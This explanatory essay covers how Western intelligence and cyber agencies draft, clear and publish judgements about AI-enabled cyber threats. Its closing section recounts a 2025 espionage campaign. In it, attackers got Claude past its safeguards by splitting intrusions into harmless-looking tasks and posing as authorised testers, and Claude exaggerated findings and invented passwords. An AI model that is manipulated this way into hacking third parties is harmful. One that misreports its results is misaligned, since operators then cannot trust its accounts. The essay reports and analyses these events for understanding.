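# How intelligence agencies produce and publish assessments of frontier AI threats

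## What a public threat assessment is and who publishes them

A public threat assessment is a document in which government analysts set out what they think hostile states, criminals and other groups can and want to do, and how this will change over the next few years. Intelligence and cyber security agencies in the UK, the US and allied countries now publish such assessments about artificial intelligence. The analysts work partly from secret sources, so they publish their conclusions but very little of the evidence. They word these conclusions using a vocabulary with its own rules.

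In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It opens with six key judgements. One is that if cyber defences lag or do not change, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will be more vulnerable to "advanced threat actors" by 2027.

The NCSC's analysts judged it a "realistic possibility" that systems such as the power grid will become more vulnerable to "advanced" attackers by 2027 if defenders fail to speed up. They did not predict that hackers would bring down the grid, and a power station can grow more vulnerable for years without anybody attacking it. The judgement excludes amateur attackers, and it lapses if defenders do speed up, so nobody could then fairly count it as wrong. "Realistic possibility" is a fixed term from the probability yardstick, a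 table UK analysts use that ties a handful of such phrases to ranges of percentages.

The analysts did not rate the quality of their evidence, a rating that intelligence agencies call analytic confidence and keep separate from probability. They also cited no supporting sources that an outsider could look up.

An intelligence assessment is a judgement by government analysts about a threat, based on secret and open sources and written for decision-makers. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, the January 2024 forerunner of the 2025 document, describes its material as "all-source", meaning classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and anything openly available. Assessments are also limited in scope. The 2025 one covers break-ins to computer systems but leaves out influence operations such as online propaganda, and this omission is not evidence that the NCSC thought the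 danger small.

### What else the agencies publish

The same agencies publish several other kinds of text about AI, often on the same website in the same week, and people quote them as if they were interchangeable.

A warning is a public statement meant to make people act. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, jointly issued one titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which the heads of the agencies described as a "call to action". *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the agencies expected advanced AI models to increase cyber risk for businesses and governments over the coming months, and that they wanted company leaders to treat this as their own problem rather than the IT department's. A warning of this sort can succeed without giving a probability or showing its evidence, as long as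 it leads boards to spend money on security.

Public warnings are often based on assessments, but they tend to leave out the probability. In its annual report of November 2026, the NCSC judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack (one that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays) using AI-powered malware would strike the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In the headline of its own press release, *Cyber chief*, the agency described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years, with no probability attached. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026), also left the probability out of its headline, and its first sentence weakened "highly likely" to "will likely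 face". Neither headline mentioned ransomware, and AP mentioned it only in the second paragraph, as something the attacks "could include". Similarly, in 2025 the analysts wrote that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and those that do not, but the NCSC press release announced that a divide "will emerge". Checking later whether the agency was right therefore requires the analysts' original wording.

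A technical advisory is written for the people who run networks and covers past or ongoing activity. In the NCSC's *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*, for instance, the agency and its partners linked three companies to a campaign against foreign governments and critical networks, gave technical details, and urged defenders to hunt for signs of it in their own systems. Linking the companies to the campaign required a judgement, but it was a judgement about past activity.

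Agencies also report plain observations. In November 2026, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with the help of AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The people who wrote the post included an incident handler and a data scientist, and they based the claim on what organisations were reporting. The announcement contains no forecast, but an assessment might later use it as evidence.

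Security guidance tells people how to protect themselves, whoever the attacker is. New Zealand's cyber agency, also called the NCSC, published a short explainer on the newest models, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, which points readers to separate guidance for network defenders and for business leaders. Titles don't reliably show whether a text is guidance or a threat assessment. The Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) has "NCSC assessment" in its heading, but uses "assessment" in the everyday sense of a considered opinion. The agency wrote it to answer a growing number of enquiries about using AI to find security flaws.

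Political speeches draw on threat assessments but serve other purposes. The minister Pat McFadden launched the May 2025 assessment at CYBERUK, the NCSC's conference. In his speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, he said the government was declassifying an assessment "that shows AI is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. The analysts had written "almost certainly", and their judgement could not "show" this as a measurement could. A year later, in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) called on AI companies to work with government in a "generational endeavour". This is a request, which later events cannot prove true or false. Ministers also use these occasions to announce spending. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the government unveiled £90 million for cyber defence at the same conference.

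Speeches and assessments sometimes overlap, though. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has used speeches to pass on formal judgements. In remarks that the defence think tank RUSI reported in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he gave the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. A yardstick word such as "likely" and a date are reasonable signs that analysts stand behind a statement, even when it appears in a speech.

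Last comes the capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do under stated conditions. Here the object of study is a piece of software and no adversary need come into it. Three terms recur in such tests and in the assessments that refer to them:

- *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The label moves, so the frontier that the NCSC's analysts had in mind in May 2025 consisted of different and much weaker models than the frontier of late 2026.
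- A *zero-day* is a software flaw for which no fix exists yet. Once the vendor issues a fix it becomes a "known" vulnerability, which is still dangerous to everyone who has not installed the fix.
- A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which testers can run attacks safely.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

The idea of a threat separates an assessment from an evaluation. A threat is the combination of an actor's capability, intent and opportunity to do harm. If the actor loses any one of the three, the threat ends, at least for the time being.

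For example, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest cyber range in December 2026, although its designers had planted no flaw for them to find. AISI's staff therefore had tools that could break into a realistic network. The staff are no threat to a British hospital, because nobody at AISI wants to attack one. A ransomware gang with the same tools would have both the capability and the intent, so the threat would depend on whether it could reach a hospital whose systems were open to attack.

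Opportunity can matter more than either of the other two factors. In autumn 2026, hackers raised the temperature in supermarket refrigerators in France, and the food thawed. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Horne attributed the breach to old equipment that no longer received updates and was connected directly to the internet with default passwords. The attackers did not use AI and needed very little skill.

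The NCSC treats these components separately when it writes about AI. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. On this view, AI affects capability and leaves intent roughly unchanged. The 2025 judgement about critical systems is mostly about opportunity, because it depends on how fast defenders fix vulnerabilities.

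*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC judged it highly likely that China intends to use AI against British critical infrastructure, and named China as the state best placed to do so. The judgement about intent uses a yardstick term, "highly likely", but the second judgement is a ranking with no probability, and "best placed" could cover technical skill, existing access to British networks, or both. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a country's AI capability from published research and from testing its models. Its government's intentions are much harder to see from outside, so an agency with secret sources can add most there.

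### The publishers

The NCSC "leads the UK's defence against cyber threats", according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. A team within the NCSC, called NCSC Assessment, produces its assessments and describes them as "independent key judgements" that inform policy and improve the country's cyber security. The team belongs to a cross-government profession of intelligence analysts with shared standards, and the yardstick comes from that profession. The team's latest assessment of AI, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028.

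The rest of the NCSC writes the advisories, the guidance and most of the warnings, so readers can tell little about what kind of document they have from the agency's name on it. The agency can urge and advise companies, but it is not a regulator and cannot order them to fix their systems. It does not set policy either. Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, remarks that the review is "not a vehicle for announcing government policy" and should not be one.

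In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies and publishes their collective view each year in the Annual Threat Assessment. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the 2026 edition to a Senate committee on 18 March, with the heads of the CIA, the FBI and two other agencies present. *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026) gives her remarks in full. She told the senators that the office was meeting a legal duty by briefing them. The assessment covers all threats to the country, from drug cartels to missiles in Pakistan, and has a few paragraphs on AI. ODNI leaves advising companies on network defense to other bodies, chiefly the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

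Intelligence officials are supposed to inform policy, not make it, but Gabbard's 2026 remarks show how hard the two roles can be to separate. She followed the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy and credited his border policy with having "drastically reduced illegal immigration". In the same remarks, she gave the intelligence agencies' view that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain". The statement about AI is recognisably an assessment, but the one about immigration is closer to a political speech, and a reader has to sort them sentence by sentence.

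The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and New Zealand's NCSC follow the British model. Each is part of its country's signals intelligence agency and publishes threat reports alongside advice for defenders. They are much smaller than their American and British partners, and on frontier AI they sometimes rely on what developers tell them. For example, New Zealand's NCSC used the phrase "Anthropic says" in its explainer to introduce the claim that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model can find zero-days and turn them into working attacks.

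Yearly reports are also well established elsewhere in Europe. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), a civilian cyber agency, publishes an annual review. RIA's *Cyber menu 2025* cites the agency's earlier judgement that China's cyber groups were "likely the most capable anti-Western forces in the world" at complex operations. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service and the Norwegian Intelligence Service publish broader yearly reports that also cover armies and politics. Estonian and British agencies do not necessarily mean the same percentage by "likely".

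### Why the testing institutes are different

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are often mentioned in discussions of AI threats, but they are testing bodies, not intelligence agencies. AISI is part of the UK's science and technology department, and CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an arm of the US Department of Commerce best known for its work on measurement. Neither intercepts messages or recruits agents. Their staff get access to a model, often by agreement with the company that made it, and test what it can do.

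Organizations that test models, such as CAISI, can produce results that another team could in principle reproduce, which intelligence agencies mostly lack. CAISI has tested Chinese models, which brings it close to an intelligence question, but a model's score is not evidence of what Beijing plans to do with the model. Tests can't establish intent or opportunity, so evidence of those has to come from other sources.

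In practice, the two kinds of body work in sequence, with one measuring a capability and the other responding with a warning and guidance. On 1 December 2026, just after AISI's result on its hardest cyber range came out, Peter Haigh of the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC advised IT teams to reduce what they expose to the internet. This advice addresses opportunity, the one component of the threat that British organisations can do something about themselves.

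## How a judgement is drafted, challenged and cleared for publication

In May 2025 the NCSC's analysts judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks by 2027. The agency has not published the drafting history of that judgement, but the British and American governments publish the rules their analysts work under. A reader can use these rules to work out what should have happened between someone asking the question and a minister announcing the answer.

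### From a question to an agreed text

An assessment usually starts with a request from a customer, the analysts' word for the minister, official or commander who will use it. Under the UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, analysts refine the question with the customer and must keep their integrity if the customer later challenges the answer. Analysts can also start an assessment without a request, chiefly to give early warning, according to the standards published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025).

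The wording of the question strongly affects the judgement. An analyst asked in 2025 whether AI could soon run an advanced attack with no human involved might well have answered "unlikely", but might have answered "likely" on the same evidence if asked whether AI could soon do most of the work.

Analysts then turn to the evidence, which they rarely collect themselves. They read what spies, diplomats, companies and academics supply, and tell the collectors where the gaps are. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council, compares analysis to fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and assessment to understanding the picture while some pieces are still missing.

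ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), officially Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), requires American analysts to distinguish between the underlying intelligence, their assumptions (suppositions that frame an argument) and their judgements (conclusions) when drafting. PHIA has a similar rule. The NCSC's sentence on automated attacks shows why this matters. The next sentence in the published text states, with no probability word, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This could be a finding about the tools of the time, an assumption underlying the whole forecast, or a restatement of the forecast. If it was an assumption, the forecast's reliability depended on the analysts' view of how fast AI would improve, and they gave no reasons for that view.

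Colleagues then challenge the draft, and other agencies comment on it. Specialists from several departments examine JIO drafts in Current Intelligence Groups. The drafts then usually go to the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), whose senior members review and endorse the text on behalf of the whole government. The head of the JIO also chairs the JIC. The NCSC's team takes advice from government, industry and foreign partners, but it issues assessments in its own name, and nothing in the May 2025 text indicates that the JIC endorsed it.

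The most formal American product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, drafts it. Representatives of the agencies then debate the text, and the National Intelligence Board, which brings together the agencies' leaders, approves it. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* includes separate directives for the board (2007) and the council (2008).

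Coordination catches errors, but it also encourages vague wording, because that is the easiest for several agencies to agree on. Both countries therefore tell analysts to report significant disagreements to the customer when they can't resolve them.

### What the Iraq failure changed

Many of these rules date from the years after the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

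American analysts relied heavily on one defector, codenamed Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. The CIA had no direct access to him. Analysts also assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, so they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. State Department analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme, and the secret estimate recorded their dissent. The public version, released the same month, left out many of the caveats.

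Something similar happened in Britain, where the government published a dossier in September 2002 that drew on JIC assessments. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review of the intelligence, which reported in July 2004. He found no deliberate distortion, but he criticised the dossier for not making clear the JIC's warnings about the limits of its intelligence. In both countries the analysis was wrong, and turning the secret text into a public one made it look more certain than the analysts had been. This step matters a great deal for AI because most readers will only ever see the public text.

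Butler also raised the idea of making analysis a specialism with its own career structure. In its formal reply, the UK government welcomed his account of how the JIC brings together analytical skills from across departments. It created the post of PHIA in 2005, and Powerbase's wiki article *Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis* traces this step to the review. PHIA is part of the JIO, heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, and maintains the probability yardstick and the common standards. The JIO also runs a training academy for analysts.

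The US Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, prompted at least as much by the attacks of 11 September 2001 as by Iraq. The Act created ODNI. According to ODNI's own summary, it also required that somebody be responsible for making finished products objective and "independent of political considerations", that the office review products in detail, and that analysts who felt pressure to change a conclusion could complain to an official, now known as the Analytic Ombuds.

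### The American and British standards

ODNI turned the law into standards in 2007 with ICD 203, which it revised in 2015. The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and informed by all available sources. It also requires analysts to meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or method. PHIA's British list overlaps heavily with ICD 203 and has eight headings: independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

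| American tradecraft standard | What analysts must do | Nearest British rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are | Comprehensive: identify the most important sources and the critical gaps |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of a judgement and the confidence behind it, and explain the doubts | Clear: use the yardstick and a method for rating confidence |
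| 3. Evidence and assumption | Keep intelligence, assumptions and judgements apart | Clear: mark judgements that rest only on assumptions |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible hypotheses | Rigorous: do the same and keep a record |
| 5. Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications | Relevant: answer the question posed |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first and support it consistently | Clear: open with key judgements |
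| 7. Change | Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones | Clear: the same |
| 8. Accuracy | Judge as accurately as possible, without dodging hard questions | Objective: make judgements that events could disprove |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps or tables where they help | None |

The British requirement for auditability goes further than any of the nine standards. Analysts must keep a fully referenced version of each product, with footnotes for the main evidence and for anything that contradicts it. An auditor with the right clearance should therefore be able to trace the sentence on automated attacks back to its evidence, even though the public cannot.

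An analyst can avoid ever being wrong by writing only what nobody could dispute, so Standard 8 of ICD 203 forbids analysts from dodging difficult judgements. PHIA addresses the same problem by asking for a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe in every judgement. The NCSC's sentence on automated attacks has all three. Its judgement about a digital divide is weaker because it is close to a truism. The NCSC reasoned that there was only a remote chance of everyone having AI defences by 2027, so there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that kept pace and systems that did not.

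ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products against the standards and interviews senior customers. From these reviews it can tell whether analysts described their sources or considered alternatives, but a carefully documented judgement may still be wrong, and ODNI cannot tell whether a forecast is right at least until the forecast period is over.

### Whether structured techniques help

PHIA advises analysts to consider structured techniques, which are set procedures for working through a problem. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. The analyst writes the possible answers across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each answer. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every answer,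 because it doesn't help to choose between them, and prefers the answer with the least evidence against it, even if a rival has more evidence in its favour.

Suppose an analyst used a grid to judge who will be able to carry out automated attacks in 2027. The possible answers might be nobody, only a few states, or criminals as well. Attackers already use AI to write convincing phishing emails, which is consistent with all three answers. In December 2026, two AI models broke into a realistic test network at AISI, which is much harder to reconcile with "nobody".

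The experiments on ACH are not encouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked intelligence analysts to judge which fictional tribe a person belonged to. The clues came with statistics, so the researchers could work out the correct probabilities. Analysts who had just trained in ACH were slightly less accurate than colleagues from the same cohort who used no particular method.

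Simple arithmetic helped far more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent. The JIO's innovation projects include crowd forecasting, which also pools many people's estimates.

Part of the trouble may be how people use the method. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of its steps. A puzzle with known odds also differs greatly from a forecast about hackers, where nobody knows the correct probability. ACH may still be worth the effort because a completed grid gives a colleague something specific to disagree with.

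Devil's advocacy means appointing somebody to argue against the favoured view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had an appointed critic with groups in which one member really disagreed. The real dissenters prompted more and better ideas. If this carries over to intelligence work, an agency that sincerely objects to a draft is more useful than a colleague assigned to object, which is a good argument for coordination despite its drawbacks.

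A red team is a group that plays the adversary or reworks the problem independently. (AI companies use the same term for people who try to make a model misbehave.) The 2004 reform law required American agencies to do this kind of alternative analysis. There is little evidence on whether red teams make intelligence forecasts more accurate.

### What declassification takes out

Declassification is a formal decision that information no longer needs to be secret. An agency can release a whole document, release it with parts blacked out, or write a new text at a lower level of secrecy. American agencies do the last of these with "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a secret report without exposing where it came from. The FAS list includes a 2012 directive on how to produce them.

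In *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden described the May 2025 assessment as declassified, but the NCSC's press notice called it a new report. The document has no blacked-out lines, and its introduction describes the formal probability language as coming "from NCSC-A product" (NCSC-A is the assessment team). The analysts most likely wrote the public text from a secret one. Without redaction marks, readers can't tell whether something missing from the public text was removed or was never in the secret version.

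Comparing the published text with PHIA's rules gives some idea of what is missing:

- **References.** Secrecy probably does not explain every omission. For example, the text states that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation "has shrunk to days". Security companies publish figures on this, and citing one would have exposed nobody.
- **Confidence ratings.** In PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts rate the foundations of a judgement as high, moderate or low, and add a statement about the remaining doubts. The statement might give away a source, but a bare "moderate" would reveal very little.
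- **Named adversaries.** The analysts wrote only of "highly capable state actors". McFadden named China, Russia and North Korea in the speech that launched the assessment, so the names themselves were hardly secret. A judgement about what one of those states is doing with AI might have been.
- **Changes of mind.** The text "builds on" the January 2024 assessment but doesn't list which judgements moved, or why.
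- **Alternatives and indicators.** The analysts warned that "technical surprise is likely" without describing what a surprise might look like or what early sign of one they would watch for.

The text also has an inconsistency that more checking might have caught. In the key judgements, "almost certainly" covers both the digital divide and its consequence, the growing importance of "cyber security at scale". In the body, AI is only "likely" to make cyber security at scale more important. A board member who read just the first page would see only the stronger claim. The discrepancy is small compared with the caveats lost in 2002, but in both cases the most widely read part of the text was less cautious than the rest.

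### How independent the analysts are

PHIA tells analysts to resist any pressure to mould their work, including from "operational" goals. At the NCSC, such goals probably encourage alarm, because the agency's job is to persuade organisations to protect themselves. In a note in the May 2025 assessment, the agency urges readers to follow its security guidance. This doesn't make its judgements wrong, but it gives readers a reason to want the confidence ratings and the references.

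In the United States the pressure is more openly political. Gabbard used the president's National Security Strategy to structure the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which does not by itself break any rule. Customers are entitled to set the questions, and standard 5 of ICD 203 requires analysts to address them, but the directive forbids shaping the answers to suit a policy.

Some of her answers do look politically shaped. In the remarks published by ODNI (2026), she reported that "under President Trump's leadership" deaths from fentanyl overdoses had fallen by 30 per cent between September 2024 and September 2025. Trump took office in January 2025, so nearly four months of that period fell under his predecessor. She offered no other explanation for the fall, though an analyst following standard 4 would have looked for one. Her passages on AI, by contrast, don't credit presidential policy with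 any results.

The bodies that produce American assessments also changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council. The White House had claimed that Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua, and the council had judged that it probably was not. Gabbard's office said the dismissals were part of ending the politicisation of intelligence.

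That August she announced a plan to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 per cent, arguing that the office had become bloated. The plan moved the centre that pooled intelligence on cyber threats into other parts of ODNI and closed the group that wrote long-range forecasts. Her office explained the closure by saying that a draft forecast had broken tradecraft standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Breaking the standards would be a fair complaint, but ICD 203 does not treat conflict with a president's priorities as a fault.

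Gabbard stepped down in June 2026, and Trump installed Bill Pulte as acting director. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) quotes a source who said the people affected by the office's staff cuts had no tasks or outdated ones. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cuts also reached the staff who coordinate work between agencies. Trump wanted a smaller office because he considered it "unnecessary and or too big" and because it employed people who "shouldn't be there", meaning those who had worked under Obama and Biden, according to NBC News reporting relayed in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026).

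ODNI had just over 2,000 staff when Trump returned to office and fewer than 1,000 by November 2026, according to the same account. Jay Clayton, who became director in August, has reversed part of this by asking some of the departed staff to return. At his confirmation hearing he promised "timely, objective and independent" intelligence from an office focused on oversight and coordination, according to Prokerala's *Trump's DNI pick vows leaner spy office, stronger coordination*. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he has also removed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files, on the grounds that its work was wasteful.

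Critics think the damage goes beyond the loss of staff. O'Neill, a former CIA official, argued in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026) that Pulte's appointment pointed to a more political function for ODNI. Curlee wrote in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and the loss of security clearances were teaching analysts that only silence would protect their jobs. Myre reported a wider complaint in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026), that Trump was dismantling much of what the government had built after 2001.

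The director's office brings the agencies' views together, and the harm from a smaller ODNI is easier to see there, though defenders of the smaller office have a reasonable point that most American analysts work in the agencies. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported in October that ODNI's head of analysis, Trent Maul, was gaining powers while relations with the CIA stayed tense. A month later, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council and that the quarrel was disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress.

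Curlee's charge is harder to test, because an analyst who omits an unwelcome judgement leaves no trace in the finished text. No public evidence shows that anybody in Washington has altered a judgement about AI for political reasons, but such a change would probably not become public.

The incentive to do so grew in October 2026, when Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). ODNI states that the intelligence agencies do not make policy recommendations, but its director now leads policy discussions on AI while his analysts assess its dangers. A judgement about China's progress in AI could support or undermine his own policy. An analyst who felt pressure over such a judgement could complain to the Analytic Ombuds. Under ICD 203, the ombuds operates independently but reports to one of the director's deputies.

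## What evidence stands behind a judgement about AI

In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to research victims, look for software flaws and write basic malware. Most of the agency's judgements about AI are forecasts, but this one is about the present and could in principle have been checked directly. The agency still expressed it as a probability because attackers rarely disclose their tools, and each kind of evidence available to analysts covers only part of what attackers do.

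### What each kind of evidence can show

Secret evidence can come from intercepted messages, hacked computers and informants. It is the best evidence of intent, since an intercept might record a hacking unit discussing which model to use against which target. It may also be the only evidence about groups that run AI models on their own machines, where no AI company can watch them. It is weaker evidence of how much the AI helped, because hackers exaggerate to their superiors and one unit's habits may be unusual. Outsiders can't tell how many intercepts the NCSC's judgement rested on.

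Incident reports come from organisations that have suffered an attack. The NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and the organisations around it between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). This count is good evidence of how active attackers are, but it doesn't show how many of them used AI.

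Some counts of AI-enabled attacks don't show how many of the attacks used AI. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89 per cent in 2025. As worded, this counts every attack by a group that uses AI. A gang that used a chatbot to edit one phishing email and then broke into forty companies without AI could add forty to the total.

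Officials also cite the number of software flaws that vendors are fixing. In November 2026 Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month, and he credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster, as Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Such figures show that people, often defenders, are finding flaws faster. Each fix also shows attackers where to strike, so attacks could rise after a surge in patches, but Martin added that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

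Academic work can show that an attack is feasible, but not that criminals are carrying it out, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers at New York University automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available OpenAI model. In August 2025 the security company ESET found their prototype on a site for sharing suspicious files and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The researchers then explained that it was theirs. Government tests such as AISI's have the same limit, because they measure what a model can do, not who is using it.

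### Why the traces of an attack rarely reveal AI

The NCSC based its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on what organisations had reported, but it is not obvious how those organisations would know.

After a break-in, investigators have login records, network traffic and whatever files the attacker left behind. The AI model usually runs on its developer's servers or the attacker's own, so the victim's computer receives only the resulting commands. A command to copy a database looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

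Investigators therefore rely on indirect clues. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid password. The group's analysts did not think the criminals had used Google's own model, Gemini, so they had no record of any prompts. They relied on the code, which had a textbook style, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. On that basis they had "high confidence" that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw.

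The script's style is decent evidence that a model wrote it, but much weaker evidence for the more alarming claim that a model found the flaw. To support that claim, the analysts argued that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a type that language models are good at spotting and automated scanners tend to miss, but human researchers find such flaws too.

Volexity, another security company, inferred in October 2025 that a suspected Chinese group was using language models. Its evidence included the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. In a passage quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, Volexity cautioned that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence" of such use. Careful attackers can also make AI use harder to detect by deleting the explanatory notes from a script before using it. And a criminal who copies a legitimate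 programmer's code may also copy signs of that programmer's AI use.

Some malware leaves no doubt that it uses AI, because it queries a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that Google's analysts examined, contains a prewritten prompt that anyone with a copy of the program can read. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns instructions on where to tap.

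The company that runs a model can read an attacker's prompts, but it sees little of the victim's network and nothing of what attackers do with other companies' models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many misusers it missed. Even with a complete log, a company can misidentify who is responsible, because some attackers use stolen credentials and look like paying customers.

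### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known company report of misuse is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Over ten days it traced the activity, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In November it published its account and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions had succeeded.

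The hackers built a framework, a program that issued instructions to many copies of Claude and kept track of the results. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security firm running authorised tests. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Most of the tools it ran were free ones that professional testers use.

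People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

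Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work. It based the figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain the calculation. In a shorter web version, Anthropic changed this to 80 to 90 per cent "of the campaign", with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each hacking operation. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. The two estimates are different claims, because that labour ought to count as part of the campaign but would not count as tactical work. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the web version's claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often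 several per second.

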